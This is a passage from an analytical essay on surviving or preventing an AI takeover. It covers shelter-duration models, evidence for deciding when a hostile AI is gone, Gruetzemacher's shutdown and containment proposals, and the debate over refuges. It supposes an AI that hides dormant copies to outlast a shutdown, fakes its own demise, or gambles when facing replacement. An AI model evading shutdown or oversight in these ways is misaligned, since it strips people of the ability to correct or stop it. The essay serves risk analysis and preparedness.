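For a very long stay, the shelter's reliability matters more than extra supplies. Extending the supplies from 50 years to 100 adds less than half a percentage point to the 50 per cent chance, but halving the shelter's failure rate raises the 50-year chance to about 65 per cent.

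If the threat might be permanent, each year it continues makes it more likely that it is. The 30 per cent chance that it never ends rises to 41 per cent after ten years and 84 per cent after 50. Over those 50 years, the chance that it ends in the following year falls from about 3.4 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

These figures all hold only if people know at once when the threat has ended. If it takes them five years on average to find out, the shelter has to survive those years as well, and the 50 per cent limit drops to 40 per cent. A better way of recognising the end could therefore help the group as much as many more years of food.

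The rates could easily be wrong. The rate at which the threat ends might rise as an organised resistance grew, or fall as the adversary removed its last opponents, and shelters generally become less reliable as they age. A catastrophe that brought down the adversary might also destroy the shelter. The model shows how the answer depends on the rates, but it provides no evidence for any particular rate.

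### What evidence could count, and what would it give away?

The best evidence would be hard or impossible for an adversary to fake. Many matching messages may amount to a single piece of evidence. In FEMA's story, people's phones receive warnings from the city, two neighbouring counties, the state and the White House. All five give the same advice because officials agreed on the wording in advance. That consistency is useful in an emergency, but someone who controlled the alert system could send all five.

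Suppose an all-clear message is twice as likely to arrive if the danger has ended as if it hasn't. One message raises the probability that the danger has ended from 50 to 67 per cent. Five independent messages raise it to 97 per cent, but five messages from one sender leave it at 67 per cent. Sources count as independent only if the adversary would have to deceive or capture each one separately. A foreign radio station, a neighbour on foot and a group in another valley might qualify.

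People could agree on secret code words with friends outside before they go in. A correct code word would show that the sender knew it, but not that the sender was free. A second word, for use under threat, would help only if the captor did not know about it.

Physical inspection can be better evidence than any message. An AI system needs power and working computers, so if scouts find power stations cold and data centres stripped, either the system has lost them or it has given up a great deal to appear dead. People openly farming, trading and running their own affairs for several years would also be hard to stage. But scouts can visit only a few places, and the system might still control another continent or survive as dormant copies on machines that nobody has found.

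A trial exit, in which a few people go out to live before the others follow, is closest to the volunteer trips of the fallout plan. Suppose scouts would return unharmed 80 per cent of the time even if the adversary were still there, because it either missed them or wanted to follow them home. If the people inside had thought there was an even chance that the adversary had left, the scouts' safe return would raise that chance to only 56 per cent. If the scouts do not return, they may be dead, captured or injured, or may have found somewhere they would rather stay.

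| How people look for evidence | What might deceive them | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Listening to the radio | Forged or controlled broadcasts | Very little, if they only receive |
| Watching from a hidden opening | A quiet period, or a staged scene nearby | The opening, if someone notices it |
| Sending a radio message | An impostor's reply | The sender's position and the fact that somebody is alive |
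| Inspecting power stations and towns | Activity that has moved elsewhere | Tracks, and perhaps captured scouts who know the way back |
| Sending a few people to live outside | An adversary that waits for the rest | Those people, and possibly everyone still inside |

When the threat is an adversary, gathering the most useful evidence generally carries the greatest risk of revealing the shelter. A group would do well to start at the top of the table and move down only if what it learns could change its decision. For example, sending out scouts exposes the shelter without any benefit if the group would stay inside whatever they reported.

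Scouts could protect the shelter by not going back to it. They might live elsewhere and leave an agreed mark where watchers could see it from a distance. The group would lose the scouts' labour, perhaps for good, and any scouts the adversary captured could still reveal where the others were.

Onoda's case suggests one more precaution. Before the first message arrives, people could write down which combination of observations would be enough for them to leave, and check that they could make those observations if the danger had ended. That would make it harder to explain away each new report. They would also need a backup for any test that depended on one person staying alive.

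### People born inside, and life under the adversary

With the model's 5 per cent rate, the threat has a 29 per cent chance of lasting more than 25 years. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it never ends, that figure rises to 50 per cent. By then, many of the people inside might have been born there. They would be bound by a decision they did not make, and an exit criterion such as "the town looks normal again" would mean little to somebody who had never seen a town. The founders would need to leave photographs, maps and their reasons as well as the exit rule.

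Nobody outside would be able to end the stay. The Office of Civil Defense expected a shelter manager's authority to rest on at least the tacit consent of the people inside, and expected local government to take over when they emerged. If the stay had no end date, leaders might keep their position for as long as everyone believed in the danger, which would give them a motive to distrust good news, even if they were sincere. Letting several people listen to the radio and read the records, and reviewing the exit decision at fixed intervals, would give everyone else some protection.

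The group might also be wrong to wait until the adversary is gone, because life under an AI system that ruled people without killing them could be better than life underground. Shoichi Yokoi, who stayed hidden on Guam for 20 years after learning that the war was over, needed to know how people would treat him.

People inside could roughly compare staying with leaving without estimating when the threat will end. If the yearly risk of death were 5 per cent inside and 10 per cent outside, they would live another 20 years on average inside and ten outside, ignoring ageing. If they valued one year outside as much as two underground, the two choices would be equal, and any lower risk outside would make leaving better. Someone who needed an operation might leave sooner, and someone the new rulers would regard as an enemy might have good reason to stay.

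Members of the same group could reasonably disagree about whether to leave. But anyone who left would know where the shelter was and might be forced to reveal it, so one family's decision to leave could take away everyone else's option of staying hidden.

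## What preparation is worth making if the threat may not fade?

Supplies for a limited time would still be useful after a loss of control if people could stop the AI system by shutting down networks or power. The shutdown would then cause much of the shortage, which could ease over weeks or months as services returned. If the system kept control, supplies would only help people hold out longer, and a refuge would help a few people in unusual circumstances. Money could do more if it were spent beforehand on making sure people can regain control and on feeding everyone during a shutdown.

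### How would a shutdown end?

Gruetzemacher divides the response to a loss of control into containment and neutralisation. Containment means cutting an AI system off from the infrastructure it needs, so that it can no longer act freely even if it survives. It might affect a single data centre, part of the internet or, at the extreme, power and factories over a wide area. He would reserve the extreme measures for a system that was about to disempower humanity, because they would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

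For accidental losses of control, he proposes automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. Operators could reset them fairly quickly once they had fixed the cause. Against an adversary, officials would authorise each step and keep it in place until someone had verified that the threat was gone.

Verifying that the system has been neutralised is hard because it might have left dormant copies of itself on ordinary devices, ready to start again when restrictions ended. Neutralising it means removing those copies too, before services return. If people lifted the restrictions too early, they could face the same threat again, from a system that had learned from its first attempt. Nobody can say in advance how long it would take to find every copy, whereas engineers can estimate how long it takes to restart a power station.

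However, Gruetzemacher suggests that power might come back while networks and consumer devices stayed disconnected. People would then have light and refrigeration, but perhaps no card payments or online orders, and shops and pharmacies might have to manage deliveries without their usual software. Cash, paper records and practice at distributing food by hand would help. Replacing the computing and network equipment would give almost complete confidence that the threat was gone, but he thinks people would be unlikely to do this unless the damage had been close to existential.

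How much to store depends on how long the interruption might last. Suppose it has the same chance of ending each day and lasts 30 days on average. A week's supplies would outlast it about 21 per cent of the time, two weeks' supplies 37 per cent and three months' supplies 95 per cent. If the average were five years, even three months' supplies would outlast it only about 5 per cent of the time.

### What does current household advice assume?

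Household advice in Europe and the United States is based on help arriving within about a week. In November 2026 the European Commission published guidelines on helping people manage for the first 72 hours of a crisis while governments organise assistance. The guidelines are non-binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposes annual preparedness day to ready citizens for future crises* (2026). The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Disaster Kits* also recommends at least three days of supplies, because relief workers cannot reach everyone immediately. It warns that electricity, water and telephones may be out for a week or longer, so a three-day kit could run out well before services return.

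Sweden recommends preparing for at least a week. *Access to food during a crisis*, from the country's civil defence agency, MCF, describes a power cut that disrupts deliveries and leaves shops empty after a few days. In *Basics of home preparedness*, MCF writes that it cannot say exactly what happens after a week, but it expects that society will have had time by then to gather its resources.

Switzerland's Federal Office for National Economic Supply recommends storing food for about a week and nine litres of water per person, but describes these supplies as "not intended to last through a prolonged crisis". It considers a disruption lasting days more likely than one lasting months, according to the Canton of Geneva's *Emergency provisions and national economic supplies*. At NASA's minimum of 2.5 litres a day, nine litres would last less than four days, though the office also suggests keeping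 other drinks.

For longer shortages, Switzerland has national stocks of rice, wheat, oil, sugar and other staples. SwissCommunity reports that officials plan them around 2,300 calories per person per day. The stocks would last at least three months. They also include fertiliser and rapeseed for planting, which could help farmers grow more food.

Feeding one person 2,300 calories a day for three months takes about 61 kg of grain, or roughly 490 million tonnes for 8 billion people. The world usually has more than that stored between harvests, but much of it is in a few countries, and some is meant for animals. In a shutdown, the harder problem might be moving the grain without the networks that ports, railways and lorry companies depend on.

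### Making a shutdown easier to survive

Gruetzemacher argues that better stocks would keep people alive during a shutdown and also make leaders more willing to order one. Suppose a rogue system would kill 100 million people if officials did nothing, and a shutdown would certainly stop it but kill 10 million. Officials who wanted to minimise expected deaths would order the shutdown only if they thought the chance of a real threat was above 10 per cent. If stocks cut deaths from the shutdown to 1 million, that threshold would fall to 1 per cent. Officials could then act earlier, but they would also order more shutdowns over false alarms.

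He hopes that a credible threat of shutdown would deter an AI system from trying to take control. This assumes that the system weighs its chances and has something to lose. As he acknowledges, a system that knew it was about to be replaced might take large risks anyway.

He thinks food is probably the easiest place to start, since researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He writes that no state has acted on that research. Preparation would also need to cover medicines and power, including natural gas for heating in cold countries.

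His other kind of resilience is meant to prevent people from permanently losing control. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received authorisation from equipment that people control, and power stations could have physical shutdown controls that no cyberattack could override. Such measures would rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a very intelligent system could not get round, so their designers would not have to outwit it.

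But someone would first have to identify every route to permanent loss of control, and Gruetzemacher does not know which organisation could manage this. Many of the measures would also do little unless countries worldwide adopted them. His framework leaves out how people would detect and confirm a loss of control, and a shutdown switch is useless if nobody realises in time that they need it. He does not estimate how much any measure would reduce the risk.

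### Proposals for refuges

Beckstead quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that a refuge permanently housing as few as 100 people would significantly improve humanity's chances in a range of catastrophes. Jason Matheny, writing in 2007, supported the idea by noting that fewer than 100 founders populated the Americas and Polynesia. He expected 100 people to take thousands of years to repopulate the Earth, but considered this a small setback compared with extinction. If their numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, they would reach 8 billion in about 1,800 years.

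Hanson did not expect 100 people to run an industrial society, or perhaps even a farming one. He suggested filling a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they find useful.

The philosopher Karim Jebari proposed underground refuges that would be isolated, self-sufficient and always occupied. He compared them to the barriers engineers use to stop a failure in one part of a system from spreading. An engineer can add a barrier without knowing what will fail, and Jebari hoped refuges would also protect against catastrophes nobody had foreseen.

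In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green look for places that already offer some isolation. New Caledonia and American Samoa had no deaths from the 1918 flu because they enforced quarantines. Turchin and Green compare 15 of the world's roughly one million islands as possible refuges. One of the most promising is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with no airport and about 45 people at a scientific station. The round trip by sea from Réunion, 3,000 km away, takes 28 days. Kerguelen has no large trees, so settlers who ran out of materials for boats might never be able to leave.

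One proposal combines islands with bunkers and nuclear submarines. A submarine could protect its crew from a short, intense disaster, and an island would give the crew somewhere to dock and start rebuilding.

Remoteness would protect people less against an enemy that was looking for them. Germany used remote islands as secret bases during the Second World War, and the Allies sent cruisers to Kerguelen to check whether Germans were hiding there. Turchin and Green accept that even if a hostile AI ignored remote groups at first, it might not do so forever. An adversary looking for refuges could start with the 15 islands on Turchin and Green's list.

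### Are refuges a good use of money?

Beckstead doubts that refuges would make much difference to humanity's recovery. He lists runaway AI among the catastrophes that people in refuges would not survive. He also argues that other people already do much of what a refuge is supposed to do. For example, more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples know how to live without modern technology. Even after a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, a refuge would probably contain only a small share of the surviving people, food and skills.

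He sees some value in keeping food, tools and trained people together in one isolated place, since scattered survivors might have trouble organising themselves. A secret store might also keep a few people alive through a famine in which sharing all the food equally would leave everyone with too little. But an armed group that seized a grain store could survive the same way.

He suspects that money would do more good if spent on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, on the skills, equipment and food people would need to rebuild, or on testing ways to increase food production quickly in a crisis. He calls this a conjecture and does not argue for it in detail, so it is weaker than his criticism of refuges.

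Turchin and Green reply that even a 1 per cent better chance of survival is worth considering. They also argue that Beckstead underestimates how many catastrophes would kill people outside a refuge but not those inside. Very severe catastrophes are much rarer than slightly milder ones. If catastrophes twice as severe were ten times rarer, for instance, a refuge that could withstand twice as much as the outside world would survive 90 per cent of the disasters that killed everyone else.

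This reply works better for volcanoes and asteroids than for an adversary, which could send more drones or return later with better ones.

A refuge might have to last only through a limited period of fighting. Turchin and Green imagine a large army of military robots that receives a wrong command or a computer virus and attacks people indiscriminately. People on an island without robots could wait until the army ran out of batteries, fuel or ammunition. A year of supplies might well be enough, unless an AI system still had its factories and power stations and kept resupplying the robots.

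Even in a limited war, the refuge might not be important to recovery. If people outside won and kept a working society, they could rebuild without it. If the AI won, it could turn to searching for the refuge. The refuge would matter most if the fighting disabled the AI and also killed or scattered almost everyone outside. That could happen, but it is a much narrower case than surviving an AI takeover in general.

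Refuges are also expensive per person. In the early 2010s, one American company charged between $17,000 and $80,000 per person for an installed shelter, without food. At $250 a tonne, a year's calories for one person would take 270 kg of wheat and cost about $68, so the cheapest shelter place cost as much as a year's wheat for 250 people. Storage, transport and a better diet would add a good deal to this, but the same money spent on food stocks could still reach far more people. Turchin and Green suggest covering part of a refuge's cost by selling places or attracting tourists, though they warn that this could make it less safe. For example, an owner who flew in during a pandemic might bring the infection.

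A refuge could also create a false sense of security. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would be permanent without a refuge, but that a refuge would allow humanity to recover in one of every 100 cases. The refuge then lowers the chance of permanent ruin from 10 to 9.9 per cent. If it also made the people developing dangerous technology slightly less careful, so that the chance of catastrophe rose to 10.1 per cent, the chance of permanent ruin would return to almost exactly 10 per cent. Food stocks could make people overconfident too, but they would protect the general public, whereas a private refuge might mainly protect the people taking the risk.

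Turchin and Green think that building sophisticated refuges from scratch may be extremely expensive, and that storing seeds, books and data on the best existing islands could be cost-effective. They also argue that a large island such as New Zealand could preserve technology at roughly a mid-twentieth-century level without an advanced computer industry. To prepare for that role, New Zealanders would need to maintain local farming, repair workshops, schools and hospitals. Beckstead's emphasis on the skills and equipment needed for rebuilding would lead to much the same work, so the two sides are closer than they first appear.

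### Matching the preparation to the threat

| What happens | Most useful preparation | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Power or deliveries fail for days | One or two weeks of food, water, medicine and cash at home | Depends on help from outside |
| People shut down networks or power for weeks or months | National stocks, and ways to distribute them without computers | The search for dormant copies has no fixed end |
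| Fighting disables the AI but leaves few survivors | An occupied refuge with food, seed and tools | Fails if the AI can still replace its robots |
| An AI keeps control but tolerates people | Local farming, medical skills and equipment that people can repair | Does not give people back control |
| An AI keeps control and hunts people or makes the Earth uninhabitable | Measures taken beforehand to keep people able to stop it | A hidden group might gain only a little time |

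Whether to fund refuges or broader measures depends partly on what people want the money to achieve. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a permanent loss of control that would kill all 8 billion people. A $10 billion programme would prevent one in ten of these cases, while a $100 million refuge would be certain to save its 100 occupants if the loss occurred. On average, the programme would save 40 million lives at $250 each, and the refuge would save five at $20 million each. These figures are invented, but the programme would still save more lives per dollar if it prevented only one in 500,000 of the cases.

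The comparison is much closer for someone who cares mainly about future generations, because 100 survivors might eventually have billions of descendants. On the same figures, the refuge would match the programme per dollar if it led to a lasting recovery in one in 1,000 of the cases. That person could reasonably support one or two refuges, especially against pandemics. Hundreds would be harder to justify, because each additional refuge would probably add less than the one before.

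People can also test broader measures while they are still in control. A city can practise distributing food and medicine without computers, discover that its pharmacies run out of insulin in a week, and fix the problem before the next exercise. Stocks of food and medicine would also be useful in an ordinary blackout, flood or war.
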